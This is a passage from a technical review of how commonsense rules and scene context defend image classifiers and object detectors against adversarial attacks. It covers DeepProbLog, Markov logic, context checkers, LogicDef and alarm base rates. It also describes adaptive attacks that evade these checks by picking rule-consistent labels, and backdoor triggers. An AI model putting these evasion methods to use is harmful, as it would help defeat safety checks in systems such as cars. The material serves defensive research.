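A second group of methods gives the network facts as additional input. The system detects objects, looks them up in a graph such as ConceptNet, and converts the facts it finds into numbers that later layers combine with image features. KRISP, a system for answering questions that need outside knowledge, combines a knowledge graph with a neural network in this general way.

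A graph neural network is a common tool for the conversion. It stores a list of numbers for each concept and repeatedly updates the list from the concept's neighbours. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, give the update as

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}W^{(k)}h_u^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $h_v$ is the list for concept $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is an activation function. Suppose that each list is a single number, the weight is 0.5 and $b$ is zero. If "tracks" has the value 0.9 and "platform" 0.8, they contribute $0.5\times(0.9+0.8)=0.85$ to "train". If an attack lowers both values to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.1.

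This kind of system still uses the knowledge at test time, but only as one input among many, and training determines how much weight it gets. The facts it retrieves also depend on what the detector found. If an attack turns "train" into "cat", the system may retrieve facts about cats and treat them as support for the wrong label. Mahmud and colleagues give a similar example without an attacker. A car's detector mistakes a plastic bag for a small animal, the system retrieves the fact that drivers brake for animals, and the car brakes hard. They blame such chains of errors partly on systems that do not pass uncertainty from one stage to the next.

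### Logic programs that use the network's outputs

In other designs, the perception network turns pixels into symbols and a separate program reasons with them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, joined neural networks to ProbLog, a language for writing logical rules about uncertain facts. Their best-known example adds two handwritten digits. The network reads each image and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The program contains one rule, which defines the sum of two images as the sum of the digits they show. To find how likely a given sum is, the system adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce it:

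$$P(\text{sum}=n)=\sum_{i+j=n}p_A(i)\,p_B(j)$$

Suppose the network classifies the first image as probably a 3 but possibly an 8 or a 5, and the second as probably a 5 but possibly a 3 or a 0. Each entry in the table is the product of the probabilities for one pair of digits, with the sum of the digits in brackets.

| | Second image is 5 (0.6) | Second image is 3 (0.3) | Second image is 0 (0.1) |
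|---|---|---|---|
| First image is 3 (0.7) | 0.42 (sum 8) | 0.21 (sum 6) | 0.07 (sum 3) |
| First image is 8 (0.2) | 0.12 (sum 13) | 0.06 (sum 11) | 0.02 (sum 8) |
| First image is 5 (0.1) | 0.06 (sum 10) | 0.03 (sum 8) | 0.01 (sum 5) |

Three pairs add up to 8, so its probability is $0.42+0.02+0.03=0.47$, the highest of any sum.

The same calculation lets the network learn to read digits when the training labels give only the sums. If the correct sum is 8, the gradient for "the first image is 3" is 0.6, the probability that the second image is 5. The gradients for 5 and 8 are only 0.3 and 0.1, so training mostly pushes the network towards reading the first image as 3. Manhaeve and colleagues found that DeepProbLog learned faster and more accurately than an ordinary network that classified pairs of images into the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit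 numbers after training on single digits, though somewhat less accurately because reading errors accumulate. A network that reads 98% of digits correctly would get all six digits of such a problem right only 89% of the time.

DeepProbLog runs the program on every new input, so the rule still applies during an attack, but only to the digits that the network outputs. If an attacker alters the first image until the network gives 8 a probability of 0.9, and 3 and 5 a probability of 0.05 each, the sum 13 has a probability of 0.54 and the sum 8 only 0.135. The program adds correctly but can't detect the error, because any two digits have a sum. Rules that exclude some combinations, such as a cat with doors, give a system a better chance of detecting errors.

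Exact calculation can require a lot of computation, because the number of possible digit combinations grows from 100 for two images to a million for six. DeepProbLog reduces the work by converting the rules into a diagram that reuses shared parts of the calculation, but some problems remain unmanageable. *Scallop* (2023) presents another language for such systems, which extends the database language Datalog and offers several ways to combine the network's outputs. One way keeps only the $k$ most probable derivations of each answer. For the sum 8 in the table above, keeping one derivation would give 0.42 and keeping two would give 0.45, compared with the exact probability of 0.47. *Scallop* tests the language on eight applications, including image and video tasks. Like DeepProbLog, the language applies its rules at test time.

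### Joint inference over several models

The addition program accepts the network's probabilities and calculates an answer from them. Joint inference can also revise the outputs in light of one another. A factor graph is a standard way to set this up. It has a node for each unknown, such as what the object is and whether there are tracks, and functions called factors that score combinations of answers. A Markov logic network builds the factors from rules with weights:

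$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is one complete set of answers, $n_i(x)$ is the number of times rule $i$ holds in it, $w_i$ is the rule's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Breaking a rule with a weight of 3 makes a set of answers about 20 times less probable, but still possible.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a train as a cat with 80% probability and as a train with 20%. A separate detector finds a 90% chance that there are tracks under the object. The rule that cats do not sit on tracks has a weight of 3. We multiply the two models' probabilities for each combination of object and tracks, divide the result by about 20 if the combination breaks the rule, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

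| Combination | Before the rule | After the rule | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, tracks | 0.72 | 0.036 | 11.3% |
| Cat, no tracks | 0.08 | 0.080 | 25.3% |
| Train, tracks | 0.18 | 0.180 | 57.0% |
| Train, no tracks | 0.02 | 0.020 | 6.3% |

The train now has a total probability of 63.3%, so the system corrects the label. The rules can therefore overturn the network's answer at test time, which a training penalty cannot do. But an attacker can still easily fool the system in two ways. Raising the classifier's confidence in "cat" to 99% brings the final probability of a cat to about 93%. Even if the rule had no exceptions, it would be 91%, because an error by the track detector would be the more probable explanation. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the classifier's confidence at 80% and lower the detector's confidence in tracks to 30%, which gives a cat a final probability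 of 74%.

Vision researchers used this approach before most of the systems above were built. Donadello and colleagues describe Markov logic networks that predicted facts about new images from knowledge of objects' shapes, colours, sizes and uses. They also describe conditional random fields, related models that connect detected objects through logical relations or through how often their names appear together in captions. The computation required again limits the size of the problem, since thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. Large systems therefore usually have to exploit the graph's structure or approximate.

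### Checks after the prediction

A designer can also leave the network unchanged and check its output labels, often along with the positions of the objects, for conflicts with the rules. For example, a cup in mid-air conflicts with the rule that cups need support. If there is a conflict, the system can withhold its answer, ask a person, or look for another set of labels that satisfies the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues mention one system that treats some of the network's outputs as unknown and keeps revising which ones until it finds an interpretation consistent with its rules.

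A simple geometric check could test whether one object is part of another. If a wheel's box covers 1,600 pixels and 1,200 of them lie inside a car's box, the overlap is 75%. The check would count the wheel as part of the car if the threshold is below 75% and the system lists wheels as parts of cars. Donadello and colleagues used a similar rule to find parts, and their Logic Tensor Network did better than the rule. Such a check would therefore probably make a fair number of mistakes on ordinary pictures.

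The check uses knowledge only at test time, so a designer can add it to an existing network, including an adversarially trained one. But a check that only rejects answers cannot recover the right label, so its detection rate is not directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a network that must always answer.

### What hybrid systems can do in 2025 and 2026

Systems that combine networks with explicit reasoning do best when the possible objects and rules are few and known in advance. Sarkar and colleagues collected published results on several tests of visual reasoning:

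| Test | Hybrid system | Neural comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: questions about computer-drawn shapes | NS-VQA (2018), 99.8% | MAC (2018), 98.9% |
| CLEVRER: "what if" questions about videos of moving objects | NS-DR (2020), 42.2% | MAC variant (2020), 25.1% |
| GQA: questions about real photographs | NSM (2019), 63.2% | LLaVA-1.5 (2023), 63.3% |

The systems were trained on different data, so small differences between their scores mean little. On CLEVR, the neural model came close to the hybrid's nearly perfect score. The hybrid's advantage was much larger on questions about what would have happened if something in a video had been different, although it still got most of them wrong. On the real photographs of GQA, the hybrid had no advantage over LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Large pretrained neural models also had the best listed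 scores on VQA v2, another set of questions about photographs, and on VCR, which tests common sense about scenes with people. The newest score is from 2023, so the comparison probably understates what end-to-end models can do now.

A more recent robotics experiment favours hybrids. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a 2026 test at Tufts University using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces one at a time. With three blocks, a system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two end-to-end robot models. It succeeded 78% of the time with four blocks, which it had not seen before, while both end-to-end models failed. Marcus has long argued for hybrid systems, but he notes that this one was purpose-built. The puzzle's rules are also few and exact, unlike those of everyday scenes.

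These scores are also weak evidence about robustness to attacks. Sarkar and colleagues point out that most tests of visual reasoning do not include noisy, incomplete or adversarial images.

Much of the field has moved away from explicit facts. Mahmud and colleagues describe a shift from fixed knowledge graphs before 2019, through systems that retrieved facts as needed, to large models from 2022 that absorb common sense during training. The large models cover more situations, but their knowledge is harder to inspect. A designer can find and delete a false entry in ConceptNet, whereas correcting the same error in a model's weights may require retraining. Some newer systems combine the approaches. In VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model writes a short program for each question, and the program calls object detectors and other tools. People can inspect the program, but its answer depends on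 what those tools detect.

The more explicit systems can be too slow for a car or robot, because they may have to search a large knowledge graph or work through many combinations of labels. They also often need people to label concepts such as fur or wheels in many pictures. Concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable attributes and derive the class from them alone, have the same need. DeepProbLog avoids some of this labelling by learning to recognise digits when only their sums are given, but with most everyday rules the inputs are harder to infer from the result.

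The third problem is that scene graphs contain errors. The system must detect the objects in a picture correctly before it can relate them, and 20 objects form 380 ordered pairs that might be related. Sarkar and colleagues note that training data contain many examples of common relations and few of rare ones, so networks handle unusual relations badly. In a defence, these mistakes would add to the false alarms that real but unusual scenes already cause.

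## Checking whether the objects in a picture belong together

A stop sign usually stands at a junction, near a crossing and a street name. If an attack makes a detector read it as a speed-limit sign, the new label does not fit the surroundings, even when nothing about the sign itself reveals the attack. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses this mismatch to defend object detectors. Its system learns what normally surrounds each kind of object from ordinary training pictures, without hand-written rules, and raises an alarm when a detected label does not match.

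### How the system describes an object's surroundings

The system protects Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of the picture and then names what each one contains. Li and colleagues assume the attacker alters a single object or a piece of background. The attacker may try to change an object's label, hide the object, or make the detector report an object that is not there.

Faster R-CNN computes a list of numbers, called features, for each region and uses them to choose the region's label. The checker connects every region to every other region and to an extra node for the whole scene, so that information can pass between them. How much information a region receives from each neighbour depends on their position, size and appearance. The features of a region on a sign can therefore reflect other regions on the same sign, nearby objects, the background and the whole scene.

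A component called a gated recurrent unit mixes this information with the region's own features. For each number in the list, it computes

$$r'=\gamma_u\,r+(1-\gamma_u)\,\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the region's own value, $\tilde r$ is a new value that takes the surroundings into account, and $\gamma_u$, the update gate, lies between 0 and 1. With $r=0.9$, $\tilde r=0.1$ and a gate of 0.75, the result is 0.70. A reset gate, $\gamma_r$, controls how much of $r$ goes into $\tilde r$. The system has one unit for the other regions and one for the scene, so it has two gates of each kind. Li and colleagues join the gate values to the region's original features and call the result its context profile:

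$$x=[\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

The system uses auto-encoders to decide whether a profile is normal for its label. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from them. Compression loses information, so the network rebuilds well only inputs that follow the patterns in its training data. Each class has its own auto-encoder, trained only on profiles of that class.

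Suppose a profile had only two numbers, and that for speed-limit signs the second was always half the first, as in (0.8, 0.4). An auto-encoder could store such a profile as one number and rebuild it exactly. A stop sign at a junction might instead have the profile (0.4, 0.8). The closest the speed-limit auto-encoder could get to this is (0.64, 0.32), a reconstruction error of about 0.54. When Faster R-CNN labels a region "speed limit", the system passes the region's profile to the speed-limit auto-encoder and raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. The background also has an auto-encoder, so the system can detect an object that an attack has hidden.

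### How much of the protection comes from context

Li and colleagues tested the system on photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object and an average of 2.3 objects per picture, and MS COCO, which has 80 kinds and an average of 7.7 objects. For COCO, they trained auto-encoders only for the 11 kinds of object with the most data. For each of the attacker's three aims, they tested both faint digital noise and sticker patterns, which they drew onto the image files instead of printing.

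They scored the alarm by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered region gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The full system scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests, and its lowest score was 0.869. It scored more than 20% higher than feature squeezing, which ignores context and checks whether the network's answer changes when the picture is simplified. The table gives the results for attacks that change an object's label.

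| Method | VOC, noise | VOC, stickers | COCO, noise | COCO, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| Which labels occur together | 0.675 | 0.810 | 0.605 | 0.546 |
| Region features only | 0.866 | 0.947 | 0.901 | 0.972 |
| Full context profile | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.989 |

The second row comes closest to common sense as people would state it, but on COCO it scored little better than guessing. Most of the system's success came from the region features, which describe mainly what the object looks like. Adding the gate values raised the score by 0.005 to 0.076 across the twelve tests. Appearance and context overlap in these results, because each region's features already contain some information about the rest of the picture. Still, the alarm probably works largely by detecting that a region labelled "aeroplane", for example, lacks the usual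 features of an aeroplane, whatever surrounds it.

Context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. On 1,000 altered stop signs, the full system caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the region features alone caught 33%. At a 5% rate, the full system caught 89% and the region features alone 83%. These rates are per region, and a picture contains several. If every clean picture had eight regions and false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per region would produce at least one false alarm in 34% of them.

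The attacks in these tests aimed only at Faster R-CNN. They made no attempt to keep the reconstruction error low.

### Logical constraints between labels

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, use written rules where Li and colleagues use learned context. A multi-label classifier gives every label its own score from 0 to 1, so a picture can be both "cat" and "animal". The paper's illustration has four labels and four rules: cats are animals, motorbikes are vehicles, vehicles are not animals, and every picture has at least one of the four labels. As with semantic loss, training adds a penalty for each broken rule. For "cats are animals" it is

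$$f_{\text{cat}}\,(1-f_{\text{animal}})$$

Unlike semantic loss, the penalties are also used at test time. The system computes their weighted sum for each new picture and rejects the picture if the sum is too high. In their experiments, Melacci and colleagues set the threshold to allow the system to reject 10% of ordinary validation pictures.

The defence relies on the fact that training enforces the rules only on the training pictures, so the penalties tend to stay low for similar pictures and may rise for altered ones. Suppose an attack on a picture of a motorbike raises "cat" to 0.9 but leaves "motorbike" at 0.7, "vehicle" at 0.8 and "animal" at 0.2. With equal weights, the penalties add up to about 1.02, mostly because "cat" is high while "animal" is low. If the attacker also raises "animal" to 0.9 and lowers the two vehicle labels to 0.05, the sum falls to 0.19, and the picture may pass.

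The constraints detected adversarial examples effectively, although training had included none, and they worked best when the attacker did not know the rules. An attacker who knew them could get past the check, but needed a larger perturbation. Melacci and colleagues leave open how hard it would be to work out the rules in practice. Common-sense rules, such as that cats are animals, would probably not be very hard to work out, since attackers have the same common knowledge. Rules about a specialised task would be easier to keep secret.

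### Attacks that change the context as well

Several designers of the context checker, including Li, later attacked it. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) made the attack adaptive by including the reconstruction errors of all the regions in the attacker's objective, so the attack looks for a perturbation, within a budget of 10/255, that produces both the wrong label and a normal context profile. They report that the attack typically fooled the detector more than 85% of the time, and that the successful attempts typically evaded the check more than 80% of the time. An attacker needs both, so the table also multiplies the two rates. The "ordinary attack" column gives the same product for an attack that ignores the check.

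| Attacker's aim | Ordinary attack, both | Adaptive, fools detector | Adaptive, evades check | Adaptive, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC: change a label | 19% | 88.63% | 90.51% | 80% |
| VOC: hide an object | 30% | 98.57% | 87.20% | 86% |
| VOC: invent an object | 39% | 68.20% | 96.39% | 66% |
| COCO: change a label | 11% | 86.90% | 83.67% | 73% |
| COCO: hide an object | 11% | 90.82% | 75.52% | 69% |
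| COCO: invent an object | 15% | 66.36% | 86.08% | 57% |

Yin and colleagues had set the alarm so that 10% of clean pictures would trigger it. On VOC, only 9.5% of the successful label-changing attacks did, so these altered pictures were no more likely than clean ones to cause an alarm.

On VOC, attacks made without the defender's weights worked nearly as well as attacks made with them. For these, Yin and colleagues made perturbations against a substitute system trained on different pictures. The exception was hiding objects, where the rate of fooling the detector fell from 98.57% to 85.33%. Restricting the perturbation to the target object made more difference, reducing the share of label changes that fooled the detector from 88.63% to 66.74%. When the attack could alter the whole picture, it could also supply a new context. In one example, it changed a car's label to television and added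 a false detection of a table in the car park. Success also tended to fall as the number of objects rose, probably because more labels had to fit together. The check makes attacks somewhat harder, mainly in crowded scenes or when the attacker controls only one object.

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker less information. The attacker never sees the target's answers and has one attempt, using perturbations made on a substitute detector. The defender accepts a list of labels if every pair has appeared together in at least one training picture. Changing the label of a crossing to "boat" fails if a stop sign remains, because boats and stop signs never occur together in the training data. The list passes if the stop sign's label is also changed to "water". The attack chooses sets of labels that fit together and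 favours changes that usually succeed.

This attack was tested on 500 VOC pictures with two to six objects each. At a budget of 30/255, it got a wrong label past the check 49 to 57% of the time on three detectors that the attacker had no access to, compared with 27 to 31% for attacks that ignored context. At 10/255, the rates were 23 to 28% and 14 to 18%, respectively. On the detector used to build it, the attack succeeded 93% of the time at 30/255, so the attacker's lack of access to the other detectors' weights protected them more than the context check did. Cai and colleagues assume that attacker and defender have the same co-occurrence data, which they acknowledge is rare in practice.

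Written rules about labels fared worse. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, built a check from WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a bicycle is a kind of wheeled vehicle. The check requires a general label to be present exactly when at least one of the more specific labels under it is present. When an attack removed one label and held all the others fixed, the check caught 94.9% of attacks on VOC and 84.2% on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs. When the attack also changed the few related labels needed for consistency, the check caught none, and the attack succeeded on 100% of VOC pictures and 99.6% of those in NUS-WIDE within the same budget of 0.004.

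This attacker could make the labels consistent without a larger perturbation, whereas the attacker in the experiments by Melacci and colleagues needed one. The classifiers here had no other defence, so changing a few more labels was easy. The same check might be harder to evade on an adversarially trained classifier, but these experiments did not test that combination.

### Wrong labels that fit the scene

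Even a perfect model of context would miss some false labels, because a statistical check measures only how common a combination is. Suppose that 10,000 training pictures show a stop sign, of which 4,000 also show a truck, 900 a bus, 60 a horse and 3 a boat. A check that accepts any pair that appears in the training pictures would let an attacker relabel a car near the sign as any of the four. Requiring a pair to appear in at least 100 pictures would exclude the horse and the boat, but it would also flag real pictures of horses and boats near stop signs, and the attacker could still choose "truck" or "bus".

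In tests by Cai and colleagues, attackers who had access to the detector's weights and chose labels at random got past the check 30 to 37% of the time, because many combinations of labels happened to be plausible. VOC has only 20 classes, and a check on a richer set of labels might exclude a larger share of combinations.

Hidden objects are even harder to detect from context, because most scenes still look normal with an object missing, as a street does without a pedestrian. The context checker by Li and colleagues detected hidden objects well, with scores of 0.968 to 0.984, but the region features alone scored 0.954 to 0.976. The checker was probably detecting regions that were labelled "background" but looked like objects, which has little to do with what belongs in the scene. For a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian may be more dangerous than wrongly reporting a horse at a junction.

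### Checks and attacks from 2025 and 2026

Another difficulty for a context checker is that the detector it monitors already uses context. The *ContextShift* benchmark (2026) places objects from COCO on backgrounds that suit them to varying degrees. It measures the fit by normalised pointwise mutual information, which is $-1$ if the object and background never occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they always occur together. The benchmark's premise is that detectors exploit surroundings that predict an object in the training data but are not part of the object. If so, an attack on the surroundings can mislead the detector and the checker in the same direction.

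*SABER* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on systems that combine a car's camera views into an overhead map. It adds a specially textured 3D object to the scene, which disrupts detection without covering much of the image. The paper attributes this effect to the detectors relying too heavily on what they have learned about typical surroundings.

The defence in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) uses detectors' reliance on context to find backdoors, which make a detector report a false object when a particular trigger is present. A detector's confidence in a real object usually depends on the scene. The paper gives the example of a network that mistook a bird for a fish because the background was under water. Confidence in a trigger object stays high whatever the scene, so an object detected confidently in every scene is suspicious. The method measures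 how strongly the detector's answer depends on context and needs no information about which objects belong together.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, replace knowledge of the scene with agreement between two networks. One is an object detector, and the other is a segmentation network, which outlines objects. Two detections match if they have the same label and their areas overlap enough. If $M$ is the number of matches, and the networks find $N_1$ and $N_2$ objects, the consistency score works out as

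$$C=\frac{2M}{N_1+N_2}$$

A low score signals a possible attack. On driving pictures attacked with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the best pairs of networks reached an AUC of 99.9%, and all 30 pairs exceeded 85%. Surprisingly, the best pairs were similar networks, and the same perturbation fooled both. It made them report different false objects, so their answers still disagreed.

Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that rewards the two networks for agreeing. It raised the average score to 0.52, from 0.10 or less for attacks on one network. Clean pictures averaged 0.91, and the AUC was still 0.95, which is better than the older context checker managed against its own designers' attacks. But the adaptive attack disrupted almost everything in the picture, which gave the networks many chances to disagree. If both networks found the same ten objects and an attacker changed one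 label in one network, nine objects would still match and the score would be 0.90, about the same as for an average clean picture. The paper reports that the defence caught a physical patch that interfered with the detection of traffic signs, but a thorough test would include many adaptive attacks on single objects.

### How many alarms would be real

Detection rates and AUC do not depend on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that a checker detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean pictures, and that one picture in 10,000 is an attack. In a million pictures there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 90. The other 999,900 pictures produce 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

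$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995}\approx 0.0018$$

or about 0.2%. Someone who investigated every alarm would look at more than 550 pictures for each attack found.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the remaining attacks. If the checker caught all 100 attacks, the share would still be 0.2%. The next table applies the same calculation to the stop-sign results of Li and colleagues, treating each region as a picture.

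| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 5.1% |

Even at the strictest setting, about 19 of every 20 alarms are false, and the checker misses nearly half the attacks. A checker that detected 90% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be real.

The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency of attacks. If one picture in 100 were an attack, as might happen at a login page that criminals target, 15% of the alarms from the original checker would be real. How disruptive the response to an alarm is also matters. A website could send each flagged picture to a slower, more accurate model. A car that processes ten pictures a second could not reasonably brake for every alarm, because a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms a minute.

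## Commonsense rules applied to a graph of the scene

A context checker can flag an altered object but cannot recover its true label. *LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) tries to recover the label with written rules, some of them from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. In its main example, an attacker has made a classifier label a train "cat", and the system restores the right label from the doors, windows and tracks. This directly tests the commonsense proposal on photographs of ordinary scenes.

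### How LogicDef corrects a label

LogicDef starts with a photograph from Visual Genome and a correct box around every object. A classifier names the object in each box, and a scene graph links the named objects by relations such as "has" and "on". Yang and colleagues took the relations either from human annotations or from Graph R-CNN, a network that generates scene graphs. The names always come from the classifier, so they include the false label and any ordinary mistakes.

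The rules look like this:

$$\text{Train}(X)\leftarrow \text{Has}(X,Y)\wedge\text{Door}(Y)\wedge\text{On}(X,Z)\wedge\text{Tracks}(Z)$$

It means that $X$ is a train if it has a door and is on tracks. A program finds such rules in the scene graphs of training pictures. It stores each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every object in the picture, and scores a chain of relations by multiplication:

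$$\text{score}=x^\top M_1M_2\cdots M_{n-1}\,z$$

Here $x$ marks the object in question, each $M$ is the matrix of one relation, and $z$ marks the object where the chain should end. Suppose object 1 is the vehicle, object 2 is a door and object 3 is the tracks. The matrix for "has" contains a single 1, in row 1 and column 2. Multiplying $x=(1,0,0)$ by it gives $(0,1,0)$, which is the vector for the door, so the score is 1 and the vehicle has a door.

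With 50 relations and 150 kinds of object, there are almost 19 million possible three-step chains for each class. The program therefore uses a search method from *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning* (Yang and Song, 2019). At each step, the method takes a weighted sum of the matrices of all the relations, for example 0.7 of "has" and 0.3 of "on". Training increases the weights of relations that help predict the object's class. The program then keeps only the relation with the largest weight at each step, which leaves a rule that people can read.

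Many of the rules Yang and Song found are sensible, such as those that classify something with wheels and windows as a car or something a person is wearing as a shirt. Others are poor. One classifies anything that is not a tree as a bush, and another classifies anything a person is "with" as a backpack. LogicDef gives each rule a confidence $\lambda$ equal to its precision, the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions in which its conclusion is right. "Something with an engine is an airplane" has a confidence of 0.94, and "something with a window is a building" has 0.85.

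LogicDef derives another 297 rules about parts from ConceptNet. The database records that cats have tails, and LogicDef turns this into the rule that something with a tail is a cat, which doesn't logically follow. Dogs, horses and aeroplanes also have tails, so a single tail can support several classes at once.

The system then combines the rules with the classifier's output by posterior regularisation, a method that looks for new probabilities $M$ that stay close to the old ones, $f$, while agreeing with the rules. Leaving out some intermediate variables, it minimises

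$$\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,f)+\pi\sum_j\lambda_j\big(1-\mathbb{E}_M[R_j]\big)$$

The first term measures how far $M$ has moved from $f$. The second is a penalty for giving little probability to the classes that the rules support, with $R_j$ equal to 1 for the class that rule $j$ supports and 0 for all others. The constant $\pi$ sets the weight of the rules. The exact solution for class $c$ is

$$M(c)\ \propto\ f(c)\,\exp\Big(\pi\sum_j\lambda_jR_j(c)\Big)$$

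Yang and colleagues set $\pi$ to 20, so one rule with a confidence of 0.9 multiplies a class's score by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. In the earlier factor-graph example, a rule changed the odds by a factor of only 20. Suppose the attack has raised "cat" to 98% and lowered "train" to one in a million. If one rule with a confidence of 0.9 supports "train" and none supports "cat", the final probability of "train" is 98.5%. LogicDef's classifier substantially affects the result only when no rule applies, or when rules support several classes about equally.

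The sum also grows with the number of rules. Two rules that are each right half the time (total 1.0) outweigh one rule that is right 90% of the time by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. If the program has found several similar rules about windows, one window may count several times.

Rules with this much weight would often produce absurd labels. An aeroplane and a bird both have wings and a tail, and a sparse scene graph may omit the engine. LogicDef therefore compares the object's features, taken from a late layer of the classifier, with the average features of each class, allowing for how much each class varies. It keeps the 15 nearest of the 150 classes and chooses among them mostly by the rules.

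### Results on patched photographs

For each object in the test pictures, Yang and colleagues optimised a square patch covering up to 20% of the object's box. On unaltered pictures, the undefended classifier was right 36.1% of the time. The task is hard, with 150 classes and many errors in the boxes and labels. Under attack, an adversarially trained classifier was right 15.2% of the time. LogicDef did much better:

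| Rules | Accuracy under attack, annotated relations | Accuracy under attack, generated relations |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet only | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Mined from scene graphs only | 33.6% | 31.4% |
| Both | 34.9% | 31.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, LogicDef achieves 97% of the accuracy obtainable without an attack (34.9 divided by 36.1), although the conclusion gives 94%. With generated relations, which any real system would need, the ratio is 88%.

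Both ratios are hard to interpret because the two accuracies depend on different information. The undefended classifier sees only the inside of one box, while LogicDef also receives relations to the other objects and the names of those objects. The results for individual classes show how much this can matter:

| Object | No attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, both rule sets, annotated relations | Attack, both rule sets, generated relations |
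|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 63.9% | 6.1% | 80.4% | 69.4% |
| Tree | 60.1% | 0.2% | 73.1% | 61.4% |
| Man | 63.8% | 5.6% | 60.6% | 40.8% |
| Cat | 77.2% | 27.1% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| Bed | 46.6% | 36.2% | 46.5% | 34.1% |

LogicDef recognised buildings under attack more often than the undefended classifier recognised them in unaltered pictures. A patch cannot make a building easier to recognise, so the gain must come from the extra information LogicDef uses. To tell how much the patch lowers LogicDef's accuracy, we would need its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the main text does not report. If that were 45%, for example, an accuracy of 34.9% under attack would still be a substantial loss. The main text also omits the undefended classifier's accuracy under the patch, so it is unclear how many of LogicDef's correct answers needed the rules.

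Annotated relations give especially strong clues to an object's class, because the annotators knew what each object was. If someone recorded that a man is wearing an object, the object is almost certainly clothing, whatever label an attack gives it. Yang and Song had already found that rules applied to annotated graphs alone, without the object's pixels, predicted the right class 51% of the time, compared with 53% for a network that used visual features. In LogicDef's results, accuracy for "man" fell from 60.6% with annotated relations to 40.8% with generated ones.

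Adversarial training is also a weak comparison, since it had no access to the object's surroundings. A comparison with a neural network given the same scene graph would have shown whether the rules helped. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks could solve the problem directly, but pass over them because people cannot read their reasoning. LogicDef does give readable reasons, such as that the object is an aeroplane because it has an engine, but that reason helps an operator only if the picture really contains an engine.

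ConceptNet was most useful as a substitute for annotated data. With generated relations, its rules were right 29.5% of the time without any examples, while rules mined from 500 examples of each class were right 24.8% of the time. Rules mined from all the training data reached 31.4%, and adding ConceptNet raised this by only 0.2 points. ConceptNet also helped organise the mining. Because it records that cats are animals, the program could learn rules for animals first and then refine them for cats. With 50 examples per class, this raised accuracy from 19.5% to 23.1%.

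### Assumptions about the attacker

The patch test leaves most of the evidence intact. Yang and colleagues say they treat the scene graph as background that an attack may disturb but does not target. In *HiKER-SGG*, Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) criticise LogicDef for assuming that the attack affects a single object, that this object is known, and that the relations are unaffected. The last point is slightly too harsh, because in the tests with generated relations, Graph R-CNN produced those relations from the patched picture. But Yang and colleagues optimised the patch to fool the classifier, so Graph R-CNN was exposed only to its side effects.

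No attack in the paper takes the rules into account. The simplest adaptive attack would aim for a label that the rules already support. In an image of a train, for example, the rule about windows may already support "building" with a confidence of 0.85, because trains have windows. If one rule supports "train" at 0.9, the rules favor "train" by a factor of only $e^{18}/e^{17}$, or about 2.7. If an attack then made the classifier give "building" 90% and "train" 1%, even without altering the doors, windows or tracks, the final probability of "building" would be about 97%, counting only those two labels.

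*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports the same pattern on four reasoning tasks. The symbolic layer could reject a planted answer that contradicted its rules, but the system remained vulnerable to planted answers that satisfied them.

The shortlist is another weak point. Yang and colleagues argue that an attack can change a picture only slightly, so the object's features should stay near those of its true class. But adversarial examples work because small changes to the pixels can cause large changes in later layers, and a patch greatly changes the part of the object it covers. An attacker could search for a patch that moves the features far enough to push "train" out of the nearest 15 classes. LogicDef could not then restore the label, even if it found tracks and doors in the scene.

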